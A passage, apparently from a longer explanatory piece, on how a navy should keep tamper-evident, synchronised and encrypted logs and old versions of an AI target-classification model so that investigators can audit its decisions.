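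The navy therefore has to keep old models as well as old logs. An entry showing that version 14 labelled a ferry as a warship is of limited use if the supplier has deleted version 14. Limited storage is a weak reason to delete old models. If each model and its supporting software take up 100 gigabytes, forty of them need 4 terabytes, less than ten days of images from the camera in the earlier storage estimate.

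The people whose conduct the log might reveal should not be able to edit it. Commonly, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so that deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain, so the ship should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an office ashore. The clocks on the sensors, the model and the weapons display also have to agree. If they differ by two seconds, investigators may be unable to tell whether an officer approved an attack before or after the model changed its label.

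A detailed log is a target for spies because it shows what the ship's sensors can detect and where its model fails. The navy will have to encrypt the log and restrict who can read it. But accident investigators and auditors from outside the programme must still be able to read it, even twenty years later, so someone must keep the decryption keys.
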